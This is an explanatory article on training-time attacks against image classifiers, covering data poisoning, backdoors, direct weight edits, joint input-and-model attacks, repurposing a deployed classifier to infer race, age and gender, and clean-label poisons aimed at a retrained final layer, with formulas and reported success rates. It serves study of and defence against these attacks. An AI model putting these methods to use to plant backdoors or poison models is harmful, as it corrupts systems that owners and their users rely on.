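# Training-time attacks on specific classification layers, and how they differ from input-time attacks

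## What classification layers are and who can reach them

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Its earlier layers form a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer or layers form the classification head, which turns the features into one score per class. Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside both parts, by running labelled examples through the network and correcting its errors. An attacker who wants wrong labels can use a training-time attack, which interferes with what the network learns through its data, its training procedure or the updates it receives. The attacker can also use an input-time attack, also called evasion, which alters the input and leaves the trained network unchanged.

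*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known training-time attack to 2006, when researchers misled software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues computed training examples that degraded support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The first backdoors in neural networks followed in 2017. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The location of such an attack in the network matters because model owners routinely replace some layers and keep others, and because different attackers can reach different layers.

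### From pixels to a label

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced an image classifier whose 50-layer version is called ResNet-50. Its input is a crop of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Convolutional layers slide small filters over the image, shrinking the grid and adding channels in stages until they produce a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions, and these 2,048 averages are the features. The last layer turns the features into 1,000 scores, one for each class in the ImageNet collection of photographs.

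That last layer is a linear classification head. It holds one weight vector wₖ and one constant bₖ per class, and for an image with features h it computes

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The score zₖ is the logit of class k, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), without changing their order. Suppose an image has the features (2, 0, 1), the "cat" weights are (1, −1, 0.5), the "dog" weights are (0.5, 2, 0) and both constants are zero. The logits are then 2.5 for cat and 1.0 for dog, which softmax converts to 82% and 18%.

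A weight vector works like a template, and the score is higher when the features match it better. In a university lecture on linear classifiers, Johnson (2022) applied the same formula directly to pixels. Because the classifier has only one template for all horses, it learns one that looks like a horse with two heads. The feature extractor is meant to avoid this problem by giving different views of a horse similar features before the classification head scores them.

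Between any two classes i and j, the outcome depends only on the sign of

zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

So an attacker who wants the model to output j instead of i must change h (through the input or the feature extractor), change the classification head's weights or constants, or overwrite the answer after the model has produced it.

Most image classifiers end with a learned linear layer on averaged features, but they do not have to. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) compares the learned layer with three designs that either fix it in advance or remove it, so that each channel of the last convolutional layer is the score for one class. Such a network has no classification head for poisoned training to corrupt, so any damage must be in the feature extractor.

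### Attention heads and multiple classification heads

The word "head" also has an unrelated meaning in transformers, and the Vision Transformer has both kinds of head. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes this model, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. Inside every layer, several attention heads work in parallel, passing information between patches. An extra position, the classification token, gathers information from all the patches, and its final state serves as the features for the classification head. The smallest model in the paper, ViT-Base, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all, and one classification head.

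Tampering with an attention head changes the features that reach the classification layer, but not the weights that score them. Every predicted label depends on the classification layer, even though it is a small part of the network. ViT-Base has 86 million weights and produces 768 features, so a linear classification layer for 1,000 classes needs 768,000 weights, less than 1% of the total.

Some models have several classification heads. Some earlier networks, mentioned by He and colleagues, had auxiliary classifiers attached to intermediate layers to stop the training signal from fading or exploding on its way back through many layers. Other models put separate classification heads for separate tasks on one shared feature extractor. An attacker who corrupts one of these task heads affects one task, while corrupting the extractor can affect them all.

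### Three ways of building a classifier

An attacker's reach depends heavily on how the owner trains the model. The arithmetic of one training step explains why. With the usual loss function, an example with features h moves each class's weight vector by

η (yₖ − pₖ) h

where η is the step size and yₖ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. Suppose somebody has labelled the cat image above "dog". The step pulls the dog weights towards (2, 0, 1) and pushes the cat weights away by the same amount, 0.82 η times the features. Other images with similar features then drift towards "dog" as well. This is data poisoning at its simplest, a training-time attack carried out through altered or added examples.

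If the owner trains every layer from random starting weights, this error also propagates back to the feature extractor and adjusts it, which changes what h will be next time. Training determines how much of the mislabelled image's effect ends up in the classification head and how much in the earlier layers, and a poisoner who controls only the data cannot set that division.

When the owner takes an already trained feature extractor, freezes it (holds its weights fixed) and trains only a new classification head, a poisoned example can affect only the head, because every image's features stay the same throughout training. Freezing the extractor also makes the attack easier to plan. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that most such projects start from a few standard public models. An attacker can download those models, compute the features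 of a planned example and see roughly where it will lie in feature space. A separate danger is that the extractor may come from an untrusted source, and freezing it preserves whatever the supplier put into it.

The remaining way is to attach a new classification head and continue training all the layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues do this to move a Vision Transformer to a new task, replacing the old classification head with a linear layer whose weights all start at zero. This removes anything malicious in the old head, but anything malicious in the earlier layers remains at first, and further training may or may not remove it.

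Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a new task, in all layers or only some. NIST's glossary defines it similarly broadly. Usage varies, however, which can mislead readers who compare papers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses the word only when the feature extractor stays unchanged. A backdoor that "survives fine-tuning" in that sense has passed a much easier test than one that survives retraining of the whole network.

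### Where an attacker can get in

NIST divides attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur. In the training stage, according to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker might carry out some form of poisoning by controlling part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters (its weights) or the code of the learning algorithm. The glossary defines data poisoning as an attack where "an adversary controls part of the training data". In the deployment stage, the model is already trained, and the attacker can mount evasion attacks or try to extract private information. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants the backdoor during training and later needs control of the input to present the trigger.

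The division is less clear for direct changes to weights. NIST's glossary describes model poisoning as modifying the training process, while its chapter on the subject describes attempts to modify a model that is already trained. Someone who edits a finished model file needs no access to the training data or the training process, so weight tampering should be its own category. NIST also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, but not by the layer affected, so the table below adds the layer.

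| Point of access | Who might have it | What they need to know | Can they choose which layer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose images a web scraper collects; users who submit samples; people who label them | Sometimes nothing about the model; for precise attacks, its feature extractor or a similar one | No. Training determines it, although frozen layers confine the effect to the rest |
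| Training procedure, or a client's updates | A contractor who trains the model; a supplier of trained models; a participant in federated learning | A contractor knows everything; a participant knows the shared model and its own data | Yes, but a participant chooses only for its own update |
| Stored or loaded weights | Anyone who can write to the model file or to the memory that holds it | The architecture and the position of the weights; usually their values too | Yes, down to a single weight |
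| Input | Anyone who can submit an input or alter what a camera sees | Anything from the model's answers alone to all its weights | No layer changes |

Data is the easiest of these to reach. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between outsiders who leave corrupted files on the web for a scraper to find and those who can send samples directly to a spam filter or a database. NIST describes a real incident on VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, in which someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family and caused it to be misclassified. Few cases are documented, however, and NIST describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in practice. In what researchers call clean-label attacks, the attacker cannot choose the labels because the victim or a third party assigns them.

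Such an attacker may need very little knowledge. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, assumed no information about the target model. They disguised handwritten digits as ordinary training photographs, paired each digit with one of the victim's classes and added them to the training set. The trained model classified disguised digits with over 99% accuracy. Its accuracy on its original task fell by less than 1% in an experiment with everyday objects and did not fall in another with faces. Accuracy on harder hidden tasks was lower, at 58.6% in the object experiment and 73.7% in the face experiment. The attack worked without control over which layers learned the second task, but it did require pictures to imitate, ideally ones that resembled the victim's own.

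An attacker who controls training has far more choice. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) separates full control, where the attacker is the trainer, from partial control, where the attacker only contributes data. A trainer with full control can rewrite the loss function, and could also freeze every layer except the one meant to carry the backdoor. Federated learning falls between the two. Many clients train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. A malicious client controls its examples, its labels and every number in the update it sends, but it sees only a small part of the training data, and honest clients' updates dilute its own.

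A direct weight edit can change one layer of a finished model and leave every other weight as it was, so any change in the labels must come from that layer. Guo and colleagues leave direct edits out of their review because they consider such methods inflexible and of limited interest. That judgement is fair if the question is how backdoors usually get into models, but too hasty if the question is how much an attacker can gain by changing one layer.

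### Measuring success

Nearly every experiment reports two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. For backdoors, Guo and colleagues compute it on test inputs that carry the trigger, excluding those that truly belong to the target class because they would count as successes even without an attack.

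A high attack success rate and high clean accuracy are each easy to achieve alone. A ten-class model that answers "dog" to everything has a perfect attack success rate for "dog" but a clean accuracy of only 10% on a balanced test, while an untouched model keeps all its clean accuracy but has an attack success rate near zero. The attacker needs both because the model's owner can test it. Cinà and colleagues note that even a customer who has outsourced all of the training can test the delivered model on held-back data, and NIST observes that attacks which degrade a model across the board usually show up in routine performance figures. Saboteurs who want a useless model are the exception, and they accept the risk of detection. An input-time attacker doesn't have to work to preserve clean accuracy, because the attack leaves the model unchanged.

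Early backdoors already met both conditions. In the figures that Guo and colleagues collect, the 2017 attack BadNets succeeded more than 99% of the time on handwritten digits, and clean accuracy fell by 0.17%. That attack poisoned a tenth of the training set, which takes a great deal of access. But another 2017 attack, which used a pair of black-framed glasses as the trigger against face recognition, succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned example in ten thousand.

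These figures describe the model right after training, but its owner may later fine-tune it or prune it, which means deleting weights that contribute little. Guo and colleagues therefore list robustness to those changes as another requirement for the attacker. Both figures also describe the whole network, so researchers can't use them alone to tell which layers contain a backdoor. To find out, they have to replace or retrain chosen layers and measure both figures again.

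## Changing the model or changing the input

Replacing or retraining layers can locate an attack only if the attack changed those layers. An input-time attack changes none of them, so the wrong label comes from the network exactly as its owner trained it. Both kinds of attack have to make the logit of the attacker's chosen class exceed the logit of the right class, but a training-time attack does this by changing the model, while an input-time attack changes the input.

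### Two lines of research

Research on corrupted training data is older than research on input-time attacks. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists a 1988 analysis by Kearns and Li among the earliest work. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) computed an attack by adding a training example and moving it, step by step, in the direction that most increased the classifier's error on validation data. A survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that a single added example raised the error on handwritten digits to 15–20%, though the attacker needed full knowledge of the learning algorithm and the training data. A follow-up chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), treated evasion and poisoning separately, and its poisoning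 part assumed that the attacker does not manipulate the test data.

Adversarial examples for neural networks came a year after the 2012 attack. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. On some datasets, including ImageNet, people could not see the change. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that the same altered image often fooled networks with different architectures or training data. They also pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, which many readers had thought was specific to deep networks.

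BadNets combined training-time and input-time attacks in 2017. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and mislabels them, then shows the trained network an ordinary image with the same patch.

### One problem over inputs, one over weights

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote the two attacks side by side. Let x₀ be the original input, θ₀ the original weights and t the label the attacker wants. The loss ℓ(x, t; θ) is small when a model with weights θ confidently gives x the label t. The input-time attacker keeps the weights fixed and solves

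minimise ℓ(x, t; θ₀) over x, subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the altered image close to the original. Attackers usually find the altered image using gradients, which training also uses. They calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, adjust all the pixels accordingly and repeat, bringing the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

The training-time attacker keeps the input fixed and solves

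minimise the average of ℓ(x₀, t; θ) over θ, for x₀ in T, subject to: average of |f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)| ≤ δ, for x in R

Here T is the set of inputs the attacker wants the model to mislabel, R is a reference set of other inputs, and f(x; θ) is the model's prediction. The limit δ keeps predictions on the inputs in R close to what they were. Pang and colleagues call the drawback of changing the input a loss of fidelity, because the input no longer looks quite like the original, and the drawback of changing the model a loss of specificity, because the change also affects predictions on other inputs.

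The weight problem overstates the power of many attackers. Someone who edits a model file can choose θ directly, but a data poisoner has to predict how the examples will affect training.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classification head has two classes and no bias terms, with weights (2, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. An input with features h = (3, 1) scores 6 for A and 1 for B, so A leads by 5.

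An input-time attacker tries to close that lead by moving h. The lead equals (w_A − w_B) · h, so it falls fastest when h moves directly against w_A − w_B = (2, −1), a vector of length √5. The shortest move that produces a tie is (−2, +1), with length 5/√5 ≈ 2.24. This changes the features to (1, 2), and both classes score 2. Any further step in that direction gives B the higher score. The attacker still has to find pixels that produce these features.

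An attacker who can change only B's weights needs to raise B's score on h by 5. The smallest change that does this is (+1.5, +0.5), which points in the same direction as h. Since h has length √10, the change has length 5/√10 ≈ 1.58. Both classes then score 6.

The two lengths have different units, so the second number being smaller does not make the weight attack easier. Doubling every feature and halving every weight would leave all the scores the same, but the feature change would grow to 4.47 and the weight change would shrink to 0.79.

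The side effects are a better basis for comparison. A clean input at (1, 0.8) scores 2 for A and 0.8 for B. After the weight change, B's weights are (1.5, 1.5) and the input scores 2.7 for B, so its label flips. B's score also rises for other inputs that point in roughly the same direction as h. The attacker could require B's score at (1, 0.8) to stay the same, but the change then grows to (+2.86, −3.57), with length 4.57, and a clean input at (2, 0) is now labeled B, with a score of 5.7 against 4 for A. The attacker can satisfy only two conditions because there are only two weights to adjust.

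If the model also has a third feature that is 0 on every clean input, giving B a weight of 6 on that feature doesn't change the scores of clean inputs. A trigger that raises the feature to 1 adds 6 to B's score, so the original input with the trigger scores 7 for B and 6 for A.

| What changes | Length of the change | Scores on the target input | Scores on the clean input (1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
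| Nothing | 0 | A 6, B 1 | A 2, B 0.8 |
| The target's features | 2.24 | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 0.8 |
| B's weights on the two existing features | 1.58 | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 2.7 |
| B's weight on a third feature | 6 | A 6, B 1 without the trigger; A 6, B 7 with it | A 2, B 0.8 |

The backdoor has by far the largest weight change in the table and does no damage to clean inputs, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to the harm it does. The example also shows that a backdoor confined to the classification head works only if the feature extractor already responds to the trigger in a way that it doesn't respond to ordinary images. Otherwise, the attacker has to change the extractor too. The trigger adds a fixed bonus of 6 to B's score, so the attack fails on inputs that the model classifies as A with a large enough lead. For example, a clean input at (5, 1) scores 10 for A and 1 for B, and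 the trigger raises B's score to only 7.

### The smallest change to one layer

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, solved the weight problem exactly for an attacker who may change one layer. Let z be the numbers that enter the layer for a given input, and let d be the change the attacker needs in the numbers that leave it. The smallest suitable change to the layer's weight matrix is

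ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖², with length ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the worked example, the attacker can now share the work between the classes, lowering A's score by 2.5 and raising B's by 2.5. The two tie at 3.5, and the change has length 1.12 instead of 1.58.

For several inputs at once, the vectors z become the columns of a matrix Z, and the formula becomes ΔW = D Z⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, a generalised form of division by a matrix. Inputs whose outputs should stay the same get a column of zeros in D. When the conditions outnumber the independent directions in Z, as they did for the attacker with two features, an exact solution may not exist, and the formula gives the closest approximation.

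In an earlier layer, d is whatever change the later layers convert into the desired logits. To work backwards from logits to d, Evans and Tanner assume that the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that near the current values each output comes from only one input. Common operations such as pooling break this assumption, and the result is then an upper bound on the smallest change. The formula doesn't need this assumption for the final layer, because no layers follow it.

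They checked the theorem on a five-layer network that sorted points in a plane into four classes. The predicted minimum change needed to flip one point was 0.421 in the first layer, 0.198 in the second, 0.151 in the third, 0.104 in the fourth and 0.105 in the fifth. They then trained one layer at a time to flip the point while penalising large changes. No flip succeeded below the predicted minimum, and with a moderate penalty the last two layers flipped the point with changes of 0.110 and 0.112. In this small network, the final layer needed a smaller change than the first three layers, but not a smaller one than the fourth. In a separate ten-layer linear network, the total change needed shrank as they allowed more layers to change together, so an attacker restricted to the classification head would miss out on that reduction.

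A second theorem covers changes to any number of layers but gives only a lower limit on their size. If the correct class leads by γ, a weight change that flips the label must have a length of at least γ / (√2 L), where L is the fastest rate at which the logits can change with the weights. In the worked example, L is √10 and the limit is again 1.12. The limit is looser in large networks. For one image and a trained ResNet-18, it guaranteed that the label would stay the same with 10% of the weights pruned, and the label flipped at 17%.

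These limits matter because owners change weights themselves when they compress a model, and an attacker can plan for that. Evans and Tanner trained networks to label triggered images correctly at full size and wrongly after compression. One was a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Before compression, its attack success rate was 10.1%, about what chance gives. Reducing the final layer's weight matrix from rank 10 to rank 8, which removes two of its ten independent directions, raised the rate to 96.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 85.1%. The attacker had prepared the network during training, but a routine change to the final layer activated the backdoor.

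### Access, timing and repair

The table separates weight changes that need no trigger from backdoors, because they differ on most of the practical questions.

| | Input-time attack | Changed model, no trigger | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The input, plus the model's weights, a similar model or many queries | Training data, training procedure or weights | The same, plus the input |
| Timing | While the model is in use | During training, or whenever the attacker can write to the weights | Preparation as for a changed model, then use of the trigger |
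| Persistence | None in the model; a saved input may work again | Until somebody restores or retrains the affected weights | The same, with no visible effect between uses |
| Inputs affected | Usually one; sometimes many, with a shared pattern | The chosen inputs and often others with similar features | Potentially any input that carries the trigger |
| Visibility | In the altered input | In the data or weights, and in clean accuracy if the damage spreads | In the data or weights, and in the triggered input |
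| Repair | Filter inputs or train for robustness | Restore or retrain the affected layers | The same, or block the trigger |

Which attack is possible usually depends on what the attacker can access. An input-time attacker must control the input the model receives. An attacker who wants a model to misclassify another person's photograph may be unable to alter that photograph, so poisoning that needs no trigger is a better fit.

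The two attacks differ most in how they can be repaired. An owner who has a clean copy of the affected layers, and knows which ones to replace, can undo a weight change completely. Replacing layers does nothing against an adversarial example, which was made to fool the clean model and leaves its weights unchanged. Even switching to a different network may not help, since Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found that the same altered images fooled several networks.

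### Optimising both changes together

A backdoor changes both the weights and the input, so it doesn't fit either of the two problems exactly. Pang and colleagues describe the trigger as a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many inputs, which the attacker has prepared the model to respond to. They combine the two problems into one, in which the attacker may change the input within ε and the model within δ. Setting δ to zero gives an ordinary adversarial example, while setting ε to zero gives targeted poisoning, where the test input is unchanged. Requiring the same change and the same target label for every input gives a backdoor.

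Their method holds the model fixed and improves the input by gradient steps, then holds the input fixed and retrains the model on a mixture of the original training data and copies of the altered input. It repeats these two steps and usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, skin lesion images in seven disease classes, and images of 43 kinds of traffic sign. For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 random test images, each with a randomly chosen target class.

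Changing only the model had fairly little effect on other inputs. Making it give the wrong label with 90% confidence lowered its accuracy on them by 0.12 to 3.83 percentage points, depending on the images. Also making a small change to the input reduced this damage sharply. For traffic signs, an input change one-twentieth the size needed for a pure input-time attack reduced it by more than 48%.

The joint attack was also stronger for a given limit. The skin lesion experiment allowed 20% of the input change that a pure input-time attack needs and 20% of the damage that pure poisoning causes. Changing only the input gave the wrong label a confidence of about 0.25, changing only the model gave about 0.4, and the joint attack exceeded 0.8. The comparison slightly favors the joint attack, which uses both allowances while each of the others uses one, but the two attacks clearly reinforce each other.

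Pang and colleagues explain this with geometry. Poisoning a model must push its decision boundary out into a bulge that encloses the target input, and every other input inside the bulge changes label too. If the attacker moves the target part of the way towards the boundary, the bulge can be shallower, and in a space with many dimensions its volume shrinks much faster than its height. They prove under simplifying assumptions that the damage to other inputs always falls more than proportionally. This argument only applies if the boundary can bend, and a linear classification head draws flat boundaries through feature space. An attacker who cannot change the feature extractor therefore cannot produce such a bulge and should expect more damage to other inputs, unless a spare feature is available.

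The researchers also retrained the poisoned models on adversarial examples, a standard defence against input-time attacks. On skin lesions, ordinary adversarial examples then succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack still succeeded close to 80% of the time with far smaller input changes. The paper describes these changes as two orders of magnitude smaller, but its own figures, 0.001 and 0.03, differ by a factor of about thirty. With traffic signs, both attacks were allowed input changes of the same size, so the size advantage did not appear there.

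The attacker also faced a trade-off in detection. On the ImageNet images, relying more on changing the input raised the detection rate of an abnormal-input detector from 17% to 53% and lowered that of an abnormal-model detector from 63% to 44%. If the model's owner runs only one kind of check, the attacker can reduce the chance of being caught by relying more on the kind of change it doesn't look for. Pang and colleagues found that combining two detectors helped only slightly.

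### A trigger that switches a weakness on

*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvTrojan, an attack that uses a model built to fail only when the input carries both a trigger and an adversarial change. The model still labels the input correctly when only the trigger is present. An adversarial change without the trigger has limited effect because the model has learned to resist it, so the model appears robust when its owner tests it.

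The attacker first trains an ordinary classifier, which is vulnerable to adversarial examples. During training, the victim's model learns to resist adversarial changes on examples without the trigger. Examples with the trigger are labeled with the ordinary classifier's predictions, including its mistakes, so the model learns to copy that classifier's vulnerability whenever the trigger is present. Liu and colleagues say that poisoned data is enough to plant the attack. But their training formula also includes adversarial examples recomputed against the model as it learns, so poisoned data seems to be enough only if the model's owner already trains for robustness in this way.

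| Images | Accuracy on clean inputs | With an adversarial change | With the change and the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.07% | 90.79% | 1.27% |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 82.13% | 69.80% | 2.49% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.29% | 39.82% | 0.27% |

The switch is clearest on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial change alone cut the model's accuracy by more than half, so its apparent robustness there was already modest.

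Causing any wrong label is easier than causing a chosen one. On handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen label 9.62% of the time when the target was 0 and 71.79% when it was 8. On CIFAR-10, the rate ranged from 52.19% to 87.01%. The attack is therefore much weaker when judged by how often it produces the chosen label than when judged by the near-zero accuracies.

Liu and colleagues' mathematical explanation resembles the worked example. An ordinary backdoor works like one feature with a very large weight, which outweighs the other features when the trigger turns it on. In AdvTrojan, a feature is on when the trigger is absent, and its large negative weights suppress other features that adversarial changes can easily disturb. The trigger turns that feature off, so the fragile features are no longer suppressed. Measurements fit this account. The trigger strongly shifted the features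 after the convolutional layers in the attacked model, but barely shifted them in ordinary or robustly trained models. So the attack had altered the feature extractor, and a new classification head would still receive the altered features.

### A second task from an unchanged model

The preprint *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes Backdoor-as-a-Service (BADAAS), which obtained backdoor-like behaviour from models that nobody had tampered with. BADAAS wraps a deployed classifier in a program that the attacker runs. The program applies a fixed mask to each image, submits the result to the classifier and treats its answer as the answer to a different question. A genetic search finds the mask. It starts with 32 random masks, scores each by how well the classifier's confidence separates two groups of labelled images, then keeps, combines and alters the best.

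One demonstration attacked a digit classifier with more than 99% accuracy. The attacker assigned the output "4" to the letter A and "8" to the letter B. With the best mask, the classifier distinguished handwritten As from Bs with a balanced accuracy of 96.45% on 2,000 letters. The test favored the attack because letters and digits are both pen strokes on a plain background.

The harder case used a Vision Transformer from Falcons.ai that separates images unsuitable for work from normal ones. Cerreta and Costa tried to make it sort photographs of faces, running three searches for each task. It distinguished faces labelled black from faces labelled white with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy. It reached 64% to 65% for age (above 25 or not) and 64% to 66% for gender, where guessing would give 50%. A weighted vote among the three masks raised the best results to 87% for race, 68% for age and 69% for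 gender.

This works because a network trained for one task also picks up information about others, and the right mask makes that information visible in its answers. Earlier work on adversarial reprogramming had already made an ImageNet classifier recognise digits by adding one fixed pattern to every input, but it typically used the model's gradients to find the pattern. Cerreta and Costa claim to need only the model's answers. One step in their method is hard to reconcile with that claim, because their search favours regions marked by saliency maps, which show the pixels that influence a decision, and the method they cite for making these maps normally uses gradients.

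It is doubtful that this should be called a "backdoor", because nobody planted the behaviour and an input-time attack could do everything the mask does. It is better treated as the input-time counterpart of model hijacking, in which Salem and colleagues put a second task into a model through its training data.

The practical gain is also unclear. The attacker needs thousands of labelled faces for the search, and could use them to train a classifier directly. Cerreta and Costa answer that the victim supplies the computing power and appears responsible for the results. A search can take about 26 million queries, which a service that limits or monitors queries might well detect, although they did not test this. The owner cannot fix the problem by restoring a clean copy of the model, because the deployed model is already unmodified. Retraining might stop a particular mask from working, and the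 attacker would then have to search again.

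## Poisoned data aimed at a newly trained final layer

When the feature extractor is frozen, poisoned data can change only the new classification head, and an attacker with a copy of the extractor can compute every image's features in advance. From 2018 on, researchers used both facts to build attacks from training images that look ordinary and have correct labels.

### Matching the features of one image

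*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks meant to make a network mislabel one chosen test image, the target, without altering it. One example is face recognition at a staffed security desk, where an attacker may not control what the camera sees. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the extractor and its weights but has seen none of the victim's training data.

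Suppose the target t is a photograph of a fish and the attacker wants the label "dog". The attacker takes an ordinary dog photograph b, called the base image, and alters it until the extractor gives it almost the same features as the fish. The altered image p is the solution of

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term is small when the features match the target's. The second is small when the pixels stay close to the base image, so that a person checking the data still sees a dog and labels it "dog". The number β sets how much weight the second term gets. To solve the problem, the attacker starts from b and alternates between a gradient step that brings the features closer to the fish's and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the dog. The result is an adversarial example, because a clean model would call it a fish, but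 the attacker puts it in the training set.

Training then does the rest. The classification head has to label the poison "dog" even though its features lie among those of the fish. Its scores are linear in the features, so the lead of "dog" over "fish" can differ between the poison and the target by at most

‖w_dog − w_fish‖ × ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

If "dog" leads on the poison by more than the length of the weight difference times the distance between the poison and the target in feature space, it also leads on the target. For example, with a lead of 2 and a weight difference of length 0.5, any target less than 4 units from the poison is classified as "dog".

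Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, an ImageNet network with 2,048 features. They froze everything except the final layer and trained that layer on 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. In 1,099 runs, each with a different test image as the target, the network mislabelled the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Clean accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, never by more than 0.4. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

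The single poison turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average but did little damage to clean accuracy. This is probably because, with 2,048 features, the boundary can turn in directions in which ordinary dogs and fish hardly vary, like the spare feature in the worked example.

Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. Their final layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The attack also worked on all 100 targets tested after they added cats as a third class, but the extra class increased the number of weights as well as the number of examples.

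### When the earlier layers train too

In a second experiment, they retrained every layer of a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, starting from trained weights. A single poison image, a frog altered to have the features of a target airplane, no longer worked. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the target's features stayed close to those of other airplanes. The attack had relied on a flaw in the feature extractor, and training on the correctly labeled poison corrected that flaw.

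To prevent this, the researchers used about 50 poisons made from different base images and blended the target into each one at 30% opacity. The network then had trouble separating the poisons from the target, and it labelled a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. When the researchers used poisoned frog images to attack airplane images, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen targets and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

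Even in these attacks, the final decision boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree. Instead, the target's features moved into the region of the wrong class. The same kind of poison can therefore damage either the classification head or the feature extractor, depending on which layers the victim trains.

The fall from 100% to about 60% does not measure the effect of training more layers, because the two experiments also used different networks, image sizes and numbers of classes.

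### Surrounding the target with several poisons

Feature collision, which matches a poison's features to those of one target image, works poorly if the victim's feature extractor differs from the attacker's, because a poison close to the target in one feature space may be far from it in another. The 2019 Convex Polytope attack addressed this by surrounding the target with several poisons. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) improved on that attack by centering the target among them.

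Both attacks rely on a property of linear classification heads. If "ship" leads on every poison, it also leads on any weighted average of their features, because the lead on an average is the average of the leads. The set of all such averages is the convex hull, the region enclosed by the poisons. Convex Polytope stops improving the poisons once the target is inside this region, which usually leaves the target near an edge. A slightly different extractor can then push it outside. Bullseye Polytope gives all k poisons equal weight and solves

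minimise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖² over p₁, …, pₖ

while limiting how far any pixel of a poison may differ from its base image. Each fᵢ is a substitute extractor that the attacker has trained as a stand-in for the victim's, and the sum looks for poisons that surround the target in all of them at once.

Aghakhani and colleagues used 18 substitute networks to craft poisoned images that would cause victim networks to classify CIFAR-10 frogs as ships. The victims trained a new classification head on 500 images, five of them poisoned. Averaged over eight victim networks whose weights the attacker had not seen, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time and Convex Polytope 37.25%. With ten poisons, the rates rose to 57.75% and 51.25%. Most failures occurred because the victim's training set contained clean frog images very close to the target, which kept the decision boundary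 in place. Larger pixel changes did little to overcome this, but more poisons helped.

Centring the target fixes the weights in advance, which makes the attack about 21 times faster and could by itself explain why centring helped. To check, the researchers tried nine other sets of fixed but unequal weights. Success generally rose as the weights became more equal, especially against network architectures that were not among the substitutes, which supports the geometric explanation.

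They also extended the attack to an object seen from unpredictable angles by averaging the target's features over several photographs. With five views of a car, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of views it had not used, an improvement of more than 16% over a single view with the same number of poisons.

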